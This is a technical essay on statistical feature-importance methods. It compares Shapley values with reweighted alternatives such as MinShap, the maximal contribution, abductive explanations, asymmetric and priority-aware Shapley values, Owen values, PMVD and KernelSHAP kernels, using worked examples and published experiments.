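An accurate model can rely on features that have no effect of their own. In *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024) give an example where the outcome is X1 + X2 plus noise, and a third feature is a noisy copy of X1 + X2. Boosted trees split on the third feature first because it has the strongest correlation with the outcome. An explanation of that one model would credit the third feature, although X1 and X2 predict just as well without it.

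De Marchi and colleagues therefore refit many submodels and score each feature by what it adds to the good ones:

1. Draw random sets of features, with each size from two upwards equally likely.
2. Measure the error of a model on each set by cross-validation, which tests the model on data left out of the fitting.
3. Remove each feature in the set in turn, refit, and record how much the error rises.
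4. Keep the most accurate sets (the top 25 per cent in the experiments) and average each feature's contribution over them.

In the three-feature example, only two submodels reach the full value of 5, the one with A and C and the one with all three features. A adds 4 to the first and 0.76 to the second, an average of 2.38. B is only in the second and adds 0, and C adds 1 to both. The scores for A, B and C are therefore 2.38, 0 and 1. B no longer gets any credit, but A's score is no higher than its Shapley value.

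Even A's score of 2.38 depends on counting the two submodels equally. The procedure draws sizes two and three equally often, but there are three sets of size two and only one of size three, so it draws the full set three times as often as the pair A and C. Weighting the two submodels this way lowers A's score to 1.57.

The algorithm's scores are not the Shapley values of a game in which weak submodels are worth nothing, although De Marchi and colleagues describe them that way. If the two accurate submodels are worth 5 and all others 0, the Shapley values are 2.5 for A, 0 for B and 2.5 for C. A and C tie because removing either one drops the value from 5 to 0. The algorithm instead measures how much accuracy is lost, so it can score A and C differently, but its scores add up to 3.38 and violate efficiency.

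De Marchi and colleagues prove that features outside the true equation score 0 when data are unlimited and the cutoff admits only submodels with the lowest possible error. A fixed cutoff of 25 per cent doesn't ensure this. If three of ten features matter, 31 per cent of the draws contain all three. If four matter, only 24 per cent contain all four, so the top quarter has to include some incomplete sets. These can give B credit again. In the example, adding the next-best submodel, B and C with a value of 4.24, raises B's score to 1.62, which is its Shapley value.

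De Marchi and colleagues tested the methods using boosted trees on six simulated datasets. For three datasets, they measured the angle between each method's scores and the scores they considered correct, where 0 is a perfect match. For the other three, they measured the share of importance that each method assigned to features in the true equation, where 1 is perfect.

| Simulated data | Measure | SHAP | LOCO | Strong submodels |
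|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple strong correlation | angle | 1.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Strong correlation, several features | angle | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Strong correlation, higher dimension | angle | 1.33 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Weak correlation | share | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | share | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noisy polynomial | share | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

LOCO is at least as good as the new method at giving no credit to the wrong features. The new method does better only on the datasets with strong correlation, where the result depends on which scores one considers correct, which is the point in dispute. The experiments also don't include an average over all the sampled submodels, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from discarding the weak ones.

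On four real datasets, de Marchi and colleagues split the data in half and compared the scores from the two halves. The average angle between the two sets of scores was 0.52 for strong submodels and 0.72 for LOCO, though LOCO was slightly more consistent on one dataset. They point out that a method can give consistent scores that are wrong.

Selecting submodels can itself bias the contributions, because the cutoff and the contributions use the same error estimates. A submodel whose error is low by luck is more likely to pass the cutoff, and the same luck makes its features' contributions look larger. Features with no effect therefore tend to score slightly above zero. One could avoid this by selecting the submodels on one part of the data and measuring the contributions on another.

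### Posterior probabilities as weights

Bayesian model averaging has no cutoff. It weights each submodel by its posterior probability, meaning the probability that the submodel is the true one given the data and some prior beliefs. Statisticians mostly use these weights to average predictions, but one can also use them to average a feature's gains over the submodels that contain it. If all submodels are equally probable beforehand, a common approximation makes the weight of a submodel with k features proportional to

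n^(−k/2) × (residual variance)^(−n/2)

where n is the number of observations. The second factor rewards accuracy and the first penalises extra features.

Suppose the noise in the three-feature example has variance 1 and there are 100 observations. Ignoring sampling error, the submodel with A and C gets 91 per cent of the weight and the full model gets 9 per cent. A scores 3.71, B scores 0 and C scores 1. With 10,000 observations, A scores 3.97. These scores are much closer to the target of 4, 0 and 1 than those from the strongest submodels, because the penalty gives more weight to the accurate submodel that leaves B out.

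The posterior weights work less well when both correlated features matter. In the earlier model Y = A + B + noise, again with a noise variance of 1, each feature should score 1, but they give each about 1.7 with 20 observations and 0.2 with 100. More data makes the score worse because it moves the weight to the only accurate submodel, where neither feature adds much.

Exact copies cause a different problem for analysts who use the posterior inclusion probability, which is the total weight of the submodels that contain a feature. If A has nine exact copies, the ten submodels that pair C with either A or one of its copies fit equally well. With a lot of data, each of these ten features then has an inclusion probability of about 10 per cent, even though any good model needs one of them. Averaging the gains avoids this problem, but it gives all ten a score near 4, including any that have no effect.

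### The smallest gain

Someone discarding features needs to know which ones are redundant, and an average is a poor guide to that. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) illustrates the problem with a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome. X1 has variance 1, and each further step adds noise with variance 1. Once X3 is in the model, X1 and X2 add nothing.

| Order of entry | Gain of X1 | Gain of X2 | Gain of X3 |
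|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley)** | **0.33** | **0.83** | **1.83** |
| **Minimum** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

Zheng and Raskutti replace the average with the minimum. Their main theorem assumes what they call null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to one context also adds nothing to any larger one. Under this assumption, the minimum is 0 exactly when the feature adds nothing to the full model.

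LOCO is 0 in the same cases, so with exact values the two methods discard the same features. They also give the same scores in the three-feature example, so the minimum doesn't correct A's low score. With either method, discarding every zero-scoring feature at once could remove all the copies of an essential one.

Null monotonicity can fail when features interact. In the model Y = A × B × C, no feature adds anything on its own, so the minimum contribution is 0 for all three. Selecting features by their minimum would therefore discard features that the prediction needs, whereas LOCO would keep them.

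For statistical feature selection, Zheng and Raskutti derive the condition from assumptions about the causal graph, which shows the influences between variables. They assume that the outcome doesn't influence any feature and that no effects cancel by accident. They also need a measure of accuracy for which a gain of 0 means that the feature carries no further information about the outcome. Explained variance doesn't meet this requirement, because in the product model A affects the spread of Y even when it doesn't help to predict Y's mean.

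Their derivation has a gap, but it doesn't affect the conclusion. Suppose X2 influences the outcome, X1 doesn't, and X3 is the sum of X1, X2 and noise, each with variance 1. X1 adds nothing alone. After X3 it adds about 0.17, because knowing X1 makes it easier to infer X2 from X3. This contradicts null monotonicity. But X1 again adds nothing once X2 is in the model. Under the assumptions about the graph, only direct causes of the outcome add something to the full model, and a direct cause adds something in every context. A minimum of 0 therefore still identifies a redundant feature.

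With real data, one can't check every order, and estimated gains are rarely exactly 0. Zheng and Raskutti sample K random orders and keep a feature only if its smallest estimated gain exceeds a threshold. For a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the threshold is about 2.4 standard errors. The guarantee requires K to grow in proportion to the number of relevant features. This is because a redundant feature looks redundant only in orders where the features it stands in for come before it.

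In the worst case, a redundant feature carries information about all the relevant ones. If there are eight relevant features, all eight come before it in one order out of nine. A sample of eight random orders would include no such order 39 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for a sample of 50. But more orders also make it more likely that a useful feature has at least one estimate that is too small by chance. In Zheng and Raskutti's simulations with 1,000 observations, the method missed more relevant features when it used more orders.

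To reduce such misses, they also propose keeping a feature if its gain is significant in at least u of the K orders. This needs care because B has a large gain in the half of the orders where it comes before A, and could pass if u is half of K or less.

The main tests used 20 features, 3,000 observations and 50 orders in four simulated models. Zheng and Raskutti report that MinShap selected features more accurately than LOCO, the lasso and a test based on covariances. They also measured stability with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features selected in both of two runs divided by the number selected in at least one.

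| Simulated model | MinShap | LOCO | LOCO repeated on subsamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear with interactions | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Non-additive | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Conditional interactions | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

MinShap is more stable than a single run of LOCO, but not clearly more stable than LOCO repeated on random halves of the data. Repeated LOCO was also about as accurate as MinShap in three of the four models, though much slower. Much of MinShap's advantage over a single run of LOCO may therefore come from combining many tests rather than from the smaller contexts.

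### The largest gain

Marginal contribution feature importance, called MCI in Kwon and Zou's comparison, uses the maximum instead. Catav and colleagues introduced it in 2021. It suits someone, such as a biologist looking for genes related to a disease, who wants to find every feature that carries a signal, even if several carry the same one.

| Score | A | B | C | Each feature in Y = A × B × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
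| Shapley | 2.38 | 1.62 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Strongest submodels | 2.38 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.76 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum | 4 | 3.24 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum gives A its full 4, and adding copies of A would not lower it. It also finds features that matter only in combination with others. But it gives B 3.24, so it can't distinguish a feature that has an effect from a good substitute for one. It can also credit a feature that is independent of the outcome. In the example with the gap in the derivation, X1 would score 0.17 because the model predicts better from X3 when it also has X1.

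Estimation errors affect the maximum more than an average. With ten features, each feature has 512 contexts. If the estimated gains had independent errors of equal size, the largest estimate for a feature whose true gains were all 0 would be about three standard errors above 0. The errors are usually correlated, which reduces this bias, but the bias generally grows with the number of contexts tried.

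Any weighted average of a feature's gains lies between the smallest and largest gain if no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. Reporting both gains would show how much the choice of weights can matter.

### Sets that guarantee a prediction

The methods so far measure accuracy over a population. For a single prediction, the values of a set of features may be enough to guarantee the result, whatever values the other features take. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call such a set an abductive explanation if removing any feature would lose this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these minimal sufficient sets and irrelevant otherwise.

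One of their examples has four features, each either 0 or 1. The classifier predicts 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of the first three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. For an input of four 1s, the prediction is 0. Fixing the first three features at 1 guarantees this prediction, and no other minimal set of features does. Features 1 to 3 are therefore relevant and feature 4 is irrelevant. Yet feature 4 has a Shapley value of 0.17, larger in size than the −0.12 of each relevant feature.

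The calculation uses marginal averaging, with all inputs equally likely. When no features are known, the average prediction is 3/16, and learning that feature 4 is 1 raises it by 3/16, to 3/8. Learning feature 4 adds 1/4 when any one or two of the other features are already known, and nothing when all three are. The Shapley value is the mean of these increases for zero, one, two and three known features, (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4, or about 0.17.

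Other size weights give the following scores:

| Weighting | Each of features 1 to 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| Shapley | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Beta(1,4) | −0.30 | 0.11 |
| Leave-one-out | −0.50 | 0 |

The irrelevant feature outranks the relevant ones only when small contexts get enough weight. Leave-one-out always gives an irrelevant feature 0, because the remaining features still contain a minimal sufficient set, which guarantees the prediction. But it can also give relevant features 0. Suppose a classifier predicts 1 whenever either of two features is 1, and both are 1. Each feature is sufficient alone, so both are relevant, but leave-one-out gives both 0.

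*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a more extreme example, a regression tree with three features in which the first alone determines the prediction. Its Shapley value is 0, while the two irrelevant features get −0.0625 and −0.25. The first feature lowers the average prediction in some contexts and raises it in others, and these changes cancel under the Shapley weights. Leave-one-out gives the first feature 0.25 and the others 0.

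Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. One can reply that the scores correctly describe average effects instead, since feature 4 does raise the average prediction as long as the first three features are unknown. The example also doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because feature 4 adds something in every context but one. But Huang and Marques-Silva point out that early advocates promised a score of 0 for any feature without influence on the prediction. Many users would take that to include feature 4, whose value makes no difference to this prediction once the other features are known.

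Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four upwards, some classifiers rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, but the proofs don't show how common this problem is. With five binary features, their lower bound, which they call loose, is 15 such classifiers out of more than four billion. The NeurIPS conference rejected the paper in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend reading the public reviews.

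Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still call the use of Shapley values in this field a prime example of a provable lack of rigour. But these critics do not object to Shapley's formula itself. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, blame the misleading scores on counting sets of features that should not count. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the Shapley value and proposes a new definition of SHAP scores meant to overcome all the reported problems.

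A different value function is enough for the four-feature classifier. If a set of features is worth 1 when it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, the usual Shapley weights give features 1 to 3 a third each and feature 4 a score of 0. An irrelevant feature always scores 0 under this value function, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

One can also drop the Shapley formula and count only the minimal sets. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) notes that the Shapley value can't be used for this because it also needs the values of other sets. Some power indices from voting theory need only the minimal sets, and *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists such indices among the proposed replacements for SHAP scores. The Deegan–Packel index, for instance, gives every minimal set the same total credit and divides it equally among the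 set's members.

In another of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples, the minimal sets of features are {1, 2} and {2, 4}. The Deegan–Packel index gives feature 2 a score of 1/2, features 1 and 4 a score of 1/4 each, and feature 3 a score of 0. The Shapley values for features 1 to 4 are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0, so the irrelevant feature 3 gets some credit and the relevant feature 4 gets none.

These scores suit someone who has to justify a decision, for example by naming the facts that were enough to refuse a loan. They mislead anyone who reads them as effect sizes. In the three-feature example, the only minimal sufficient set for the model 2A + C is A and C together. Each would get half the credit, and C would still get half if its coefficient were 0.01. A guarantee also has to hold for every combination of values, even those of A and B that hardly ever occur. Marques-Silva describes work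 that restricts the guarantee to realistic inputs, or to inputs close to the one in question. Restricting it to nearby inputs also makes it feasible to handle larger neural networks, for which finding even one minimal set has been a challenge since 2019.

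## Weighting the orders in which features enter

Most of the reweighted scores described so far no longer add up to the value of the full model. One can change the weights and keep efficiency by going back to the random-order form of the Shapley value and making some orders of entry more likely than others.

The gains in any one order add up to the value of the full model, because each gain starts from the value that the previous feature reached. The features' average gains therefore add up to the same value, whatever probabilities the orders are given. Game theorists call such an average a random-order value.

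In the three-feature example, only the relative position of A and B matters. If A comes before B with probability r, the scores are

A = 0.76 + 3.24r, B = 3.24(1 − r), C = 1

The Shapley value has r = 1/2. The difference between A and B can now take any value from −2.48 to 4, whereas every size-only weighting fixes it at 0.76.

### Weber's theorem

Suppose each feature's score is a weighted average of its gains, with non-negative weights that sum to one but may differ between features. Weber proved in 1988 that if these scores satisfy efficiency, meaning they add up to the value of the full model for every value function, then some probability distribution over the orders in which features enter produces them.

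To see why, write p_j(S) for the weight that feature j's score puts on context S. For the sum of all scores to equal the value of the full model, v(S) has to cancel for every S between the empty and the full set:

Σ p_i(S without i), over all i in S = Σ p_j(S), over all j not in S

This is the condition that determined the Shapley weights earlier, except that the weights may now differ between features. The left side is the probability of arriving at S, and the right side is the probability of leaving it. One can therefore build a random order by starting from the empty set and, at each set S, adding feature j with probability p_j(S) divided by the sum on the right. The features added before j are then exactly those in S with probability p_j(S).

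The random-order values are what remains of Shapley's theory when one drops symmetry, keeps the other three axioms and adds monotonicity, which forbids negative scores when adding features never lowers the value. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem this way, while *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) omits monotonicity. Without it, one could give the orders with A first a total weight of 1.5 and the others a total of −0.5. A would then score 5.62 and B −1.62, which still add up to 4, although B never makes a model worse.

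A distribution over orders that is fixed in advance keeps linearity but generally violates symmetry. Computing the distribution from the data can preserve symmetry, but linearity is lost. In *Marginalist and Efficient Values for TU Games*, Khmelnitskaya (1999) shows, without assuming linearity, that a rule is a random-order value if it is efficient and monotonic, gives nothing to a feature that adds nothing, and bases each feature's score only on that feature's own gains. Therefore, if the order weights depend on the data, a feature's score must also depend on the other features' gains.

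### Causes before effects

Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge to weight the orders. Their asymmetric Shapley values usually give equal probability to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and zero probability to the rest. They call this the distal approach, because it credits root causes. The proximate approach instead puts effects before their causes.

The scores of A and B then depend on why the two are correlated:

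| Source of the correlation | Causes first | Effects first |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | A 4, B 0 | A 0.76, B 3.24 |
| B causes A | A 0.76, B 3.24 | A 4, B 0 |
| An unrecorded variable causes both | A 2.38, B 1.62 | A 2.38, B 1.62 |

If B is a sensor that responds to A, having causes enter first gives A all the credit. If B causes A, then raising B by one unit raises A by 0.9 and Y by 1.8. This indirect effect produces the variance of 3.24 credited to B, so the score is sensible even though B's coefficient is 0. In the third case, neither feature causes the other, so every order is allowed and B keeps its Shapley value, although changing B would not change Y. The proximate approach is risky when B is a sensor, because it credits B as if A affected Y through it.

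*Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) uses similar causal diagrams to question the exclusion property. A feature with a zero coefficient may influence the outcome through other features, and a score of 0 would then mislead someone deciding where to intervene. The correct diagram can't be determined from the regression alone. Grömping therefore sees the equalizing effect of the Shapley weights as a reasonable precaution against uncertainty about the causal structure. In the example, the Shapley values are the average of the "A causes B" and "B causes A" scores.

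Frye and colleagues tested the distal approach on census data with 12 features, using a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to enter before the other eight features, a condition that one in 495 of the possible orders meets. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, about 3 per cent of the model's accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and because it enters before them, it gets the credit for the information it shares with them.

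They used the opposite order to test for discrimination in simulated college admissions. In one dataset, the university admits 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, but only because more women apply to the more competitive department. In the other, men also benefit from referrals that the data don't record. The ordinary Shapley value of gender is positive in both, but when department enters before gender, gender's score is close to 0 in the first dataset and clearly positive in the second. The test works only if the choice of department is fair. If the university steered women towards the competitive department, gender would still score close to 0.

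Restricting the orders also makes sums of scores easy to interpret. If a group of features always enters before all the others, its scores add up to the value of the submodel on that group, and the remaining scores add up to what the other features contribute beyond that. Frye and colleagues checked this on one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps, which a model used to detect seizures. The running total of the asymmetric values closely followed the accuracy of separate models trained on the first t steps. The asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the Shapley values stayed spread over the whole second. This drop doesn't mean that the start of a recording is special, because each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a longer signal. Entering the steps in reverse would probably make the last ones look important.

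### When the causal order is uncertain

Weighting by causal order requires someone to know that order. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal information would negate the benefits, and advise users to have a domain expert verify the information. A partial order is enough. The software package *shapr* (2025), for instance, lets users treat features equally when they don't know their order. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, considers a single fixed order unacceptable except in the rare cases where the features have a natural order.

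*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* measures how much the choice of causal graph matters. Lee and colleagues repeated the census experiment with a more detailed graph, which puts education before occupation, for example, and the scores changed noticeably. They then deleted or added single arrows in that graph. Most of these changes moved the scores by less than 5 per cent overall, but a few moved them much more. An analyst can use this check to find which causal assumptions most need verifying.

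The same method lets users delay a feature without forbidding any order. Each feature has a weight. The method fills the order from the last place to the first, choosing among the features allowed in each place with probability proportional to their weights. A correction factor makes all allowed orders equally likely when the weights are equal. If no causal rule applies and B has nine times the weight of A, A comes before B in 90 per cent of orders, so A scores 3.68 and B scores 0.32. In the census data, delaying age, sex or race lowered their scores, while delaying native country, relationship or occupation raised theirs. Delaying a feature can raise its score because some features are more useful in combination with others.

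Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, turn the causal rules themselves into preferences. Every pair of features can have a priority of some strength, and an order becomes less likely the more priority it violates. Without individual weights, its probability is proportional to

exp( −β × total strength of the violated priorities )

At β = 0 all orders are equally likely, and as β grows the priorities become strict rules. The priorities may contradict one another, for instance when A should precede B, B should precede C and C should precede A.

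Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A causes B and a 20 per cent chance that B causes A. One can choose β so that an order with B before A is a quarter as likely as one with A before B. A then scores 3.35 and B scores 0.65. These scores are averages over the expert's two hypotheses and are correct under neither. Lee and colleagues don't recommend a particular β because they see no undisputed test for choosing one. They suggest reporting the scores over a range of values. Their main application is to groups of language models that answer questions together, so it offers no direct evidence about features.

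### Keeping groups together

The Owen value allows only orders in which the members of a group enter one right after another. The groups enter in random order, and so do the features within each group. As Naudot and colleagues define it, the weight of a context is the product of two Shapley weights, one for the groups and one for the features in j's own group:

[ t! (m − 1 − t)! / m! ] × [ k! (g − 1 − k)! / g! ]

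Here m is the number of groups, and t is the number of other groups the context contains. j's own group has g features, k of which are in the context. Contexts that contain only part of another group have weight 0.

Grouping makes no difference in the three-feature example, because the reverse of every allowed order is also allowed, so A still comes before B half the time. Grouping does help when a feature is duplicated. In the earlier example, adding a second sensor identical to B lowered A's Shapley value to 1.84. If the two sensors form a group, A comes before both in half of the allowed orders and scores 2.38 again, and each sensor gets 0.81. Adding more copies to the group would not change A's score. This addresses Kumar and colleagues' worry about fairness audits with a duplicated feature.

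But the scores depend on the choice of groups. Naudot and colleagues suggest grouping features by source or by similarity of meaning. Grouping by correlation instead would put A with both sensors, and A's score would fall back to 1.84. Grouping also violates symmetry. In the model Y = A × B × C with independent features, grouping A and B gives them 1/4 each and C 1/2, although the three are interchangeable.

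### Orders that leave little unexplained

The order probabilities can also come from the data. Some researchers select features stepwise and credit each one with its gain on entry, which amounts to giving a single order a probability of 1. Grömping points out that this can be arbitrary. In the model Y = A + B + noise, where A and B have correlation 0.9, the two features are equally good, so sampling error determines which one enters first. That feature gets 3.61 and the other gets 0.19.

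The proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), which Barry Feldman proposed in 2005, is less extreme. It gives more weight to orders in which the early features explain most of the variance that the full model explains. After each feature enters, the shortfall is the variance explained by the full model minus the variance explained by the submodel. An order's weight is proportional to one over the product of these shortfalls, excluding the last, which is always 0. With three uncorrelated features, all six orders get equal weight if the coefficients are equal. Grömping calculates that if the coefficients are 4, 1 and 0.3, the order from largest to smallest gets 86 per cent of the weight.

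In the three-feature example, the formula divides by zero because the shortfall after A and C is zero. Giving B a small coefficient b and letting b approach zero avoids this. The shortfall after A and C is then 0.19b², which is b² times the part of B's variance that A can't predict. The other shortfalls approach the values in the table.

| Order | Shortfall after one feature | Shortfall after two | Relative weight |
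|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.19b² | 5.26/b² |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0.19b² | 1.32/b² |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 1.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| B, A, C | 1.76 | 1 | 0.57 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

As b approaches 0, only the first two weights grow without limit. At b = 0.1 the first two orders already have 99.6 per cent of the probability, and in the limit they have all of it, split 4 to 1. B enters last in both orders and adds nothing, so A scores 4, B scores 0 and C scores 1, which adds up to 5.

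The same reasoning applies to any number of features without effect. The shortfall disappears once all the features that matter are in the model, so an order in which they are all in earlier has more vanishing factors in its product. The orders with the most vanishing factors are those that put all the features without effect last, and only these orders keep any probability. Grömping's 2015 review calls PMVD the only known way of dividing explained variance that never gives a negative share and always gives 0 to a feature with a zero coefficient. Strictly speaking, crediting features in the order that backward selection produces also meets both conditions, but it is arbitrary in the way described above.

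With two features, PMVD rescales their LOCO scores to add up to the value of the full model. For A and B alone, the LOCO scores are 0.76 and 0, so A gets the full value of 4. PMVD does not simply rescale when there are more features. In the three-feature example, rescaling the LOCO scores would give A a lower score than C, but PMVD does not.

The weights must use the variance still missing. Dividing by the variance explained so far at each step would give B 1.79, even more than its Shapley value. Feldman's *A Theory of Attribution* expresses the difference between these two weightings through the dual game, which values a set of features by what the full model loses without it. A game and its dual have the same Shapley values but generally different proportional values.

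*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* extends the method from linear models to any regression function. It proves that features without effect score 0 and all others score above 0, provided that no feature is an exact function of the others. The paper recommends reading these scores alongside Shapley values. In the example, B's score of 0 and Shapley value of 1.62 together show that B carries a signal but isn't needed in the model.

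### What proportional weights can't do

The scores 4, 0 and 1 are also the decorrelated LOCO scores, but this agreement depends on B having no effect. In the model Y = A + B + noise, where decorrelated LOCO is 1 for each feature, PMVD gives each 1.9. No weighting of the orders could give both features a score of 1, because the scores must add up to 3.8.

The two methods give different scores when strongly correlated features have unequal coefficients. If the coefficients are 2 and 1 and the correlation is close to 1, the pair explains about 9. The Shapley values approach 4.5 each, whereas PMVD gives 7.2 and 1.8, in proportion to the squared coefficients. But when two features are nearly copies, it is hard to tell from data whether the coefficients are 2 and 1 or 1.5 and 1.5, and the PMVD scores depend on that difference.

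For example, if the correlation between A and B rises to 0.99 and we estimate the model from 100 observations with a noise variance of 1, the standard error of B's coefficient is about 0.71. An error in B's coefficient also pushes A's in the opposite direction, because the data determine the sum of the two coefficients much more precisely than either one.

| Estimated coefficient of B | Estimated coefficient of A | PMVD of A | PMVD of B |
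|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the true value | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| one standard error too high | 1.30 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| two standard errors too high | 0.60 | 0.6 | 3.4 |

About one sample in 40 has an error at least as large as the one in the last row, in the same direction, which reverses the ranking. The Shapley values give B credit it doesn't deserve, but they stay close to 2 for both features in all three rows. If B becomes an exact copy of A, the proportional scores jump from 4 and 0 to 2 each, because the data no longer distinguish the two features. Feldman reports that attributions were stable across several econometric models, but that comparison doesn't address the sampling error within one model.

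### Sharing dividends instead of choosing orders

Il Idrissi and colleagues place all these methods in two general families, the Weber set and the Harsanyi set. The Weber set consists of the random-order values. Methods in the Harsanyi set first calculate a dividend for every set of features, which is the set's value minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets. They then share each dividend among the set's members. The shares can't be negative, and they must sum to one, so the scores again add up to the value of the full model.

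In the three-feature example, the dividends of A, B and C are 4, 3.24 and 1. The pair A and B has a dividend of 4 − 4 − 3.24 = −3.24 because the two features share 3.24 of information, and all other dividends are 0. Splitting this overlap equally subtracts 1.62 from each feature and gives the Shapley values, 2.38 for A and 1.62 for B. Subtracting all of it from B gives 4 for A and 0 for B, while subtracting all of it from A gives 0.76 for A and 3.24 for B.

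Every random-order value shares dividends in this way. Whichever member of a set enters last completes the set and receives its dividend, so a feature's share is the probability that it enters last among the members. But some ways of sharing dividends don't correspond to any distribution over orders. Suppose three features are exact copies and any one of them explains 1. Each feature then has a dividend of 1, each pair −1, and all three together 1. One could give the first copy the full dividends of both its pairs and no share of the dividend of all three, for a score of −1. No distribution over orders can do this, because the first copy would always have to enter after the other two, and it would then also receive the dividend of all three. A negative score would be hard to justify for explained variance, because adding a feature never lowers the variance explained.

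## Weights in the regression form, and how modified values are computed

Most of the scores so far are weighted averages of a feature's gains. KernelSHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, computes Shapley values without calculating any gains. It fits a regression to the submodels' values, using its own kernel weights. Changing these kernel weights has different effects from changing the weights on contexts, though the two are easy to confuse.

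### The Shapley kernel

The regression looks for scores whose sums come close to the submodels' values. The error for a submodel S is v(S) minus the sum of the scores of the features in S. If the empty submodel has value 0, the Shapley values are the scores that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, where each submodel of s features has the weight

k(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

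and C(d, s) is the number of submodels of that size. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full submodel, which means that the fit has to match these two exactly. In practice, as Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, explain, one can give them a very large weight such as a million. With four features, the two kinds of weights are as follows.

| Number of features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
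|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley weight on a context of that size | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | none |
| Kernel weight on a submodel of that size | infinite | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | infinite |

In the three-feature example, the kernel gives all six submodels between the empty and the full one the same weight, 1/3. The Shapley values are 2.38 for A, 1.62 for B and 1 for C, so they predict 3.38 for A and C together, but this pair explains 5. The prediction is also 1.62 too low for A alone, for B alone, and for B and C together. It is exact for C alone and for A and B together. Among all scores that add up to 5, the Shapley values have the smallest sum of squared errors.

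The link between the two kinds of weights comes from comparing two features i and j. At the best fit, moving a little of the score from i to j must not reduce the squared errors. Such a move affects only submodels that contain one of the two features. Write x for the scores and T for any set of t features that contains neither i nor j. The condition for the best fit is then

Σ k(t + 1) × [ v(T with i) − v(T with j) − (x_i − x_j) ] = 0

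The difference between the two scores is therefore a weighted average of how much more i adds than j to the same set. Size-only weights led to the same kind of average earlier, with p_t + p_(t+1) as the weight, where p_t is the weight on a context of size t. A kernel therefore reproduces the score differences of a semivalue if

k(s) = p_(s−1) + p_s

up to a constant factor. For four features, the Shapley weights give 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, which have the same ratios as 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4.

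### Changing the kernel

The kernel determines only the differences between scores, not their total. According to Li and colleagues, the regression for any semivalue gives the scores up to a constant that is the same for every feature. For the Shapley value, efficiency supplies the total. Witter and colleagues point out that other weightings usually require a separate estimate of the total, which adds another source of error.

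The Banzhaf value weights all contexts equally, so its kernel is constant, and an unweighted regression on all submodels gives the exact scores if the regression also fits the intercept. The weighted Banzhaf value comes from weighting each submodel by the probability of selecting exactly its features when each feature is included independently with probability q.

This regression also shows how well any sum of scores can describe the submodels. In the three-feature example, the intercept is 0.81 and every error is 0.81 in size, which leaves 22 per cent of the variance in v(S) unexplained. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) use this share to measure how independently features inside a language model act. They fit the regression on 256 sampled subsets of 16 features and test it on 128 others. Adding terms for pairs of features raised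 the average rank correlation with the true responses from 0.978 to 0.996. An analyst could use a similar check to detect cases where one score per feature will describe the submodels poorly, whatever the weights.

Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo studied regressions with other kernels in 1998. Changing the kernel while still requiring the scores to add up to the full model's value generally does not produce a semivalue. For example, the kernel for Beta(1,4) gives the correct differences between scores, but the requirement adds 0.65 to every score, raising the total from 3.06 to 5. C then scores 1.65, although its gain is 1 in every context. A column of random numbers added to the data scores 0.49. This violates the dummy axiom. Someone who edits the kernel in a KernelSHAP program to favour large submodels may therefore give credit to useless features.

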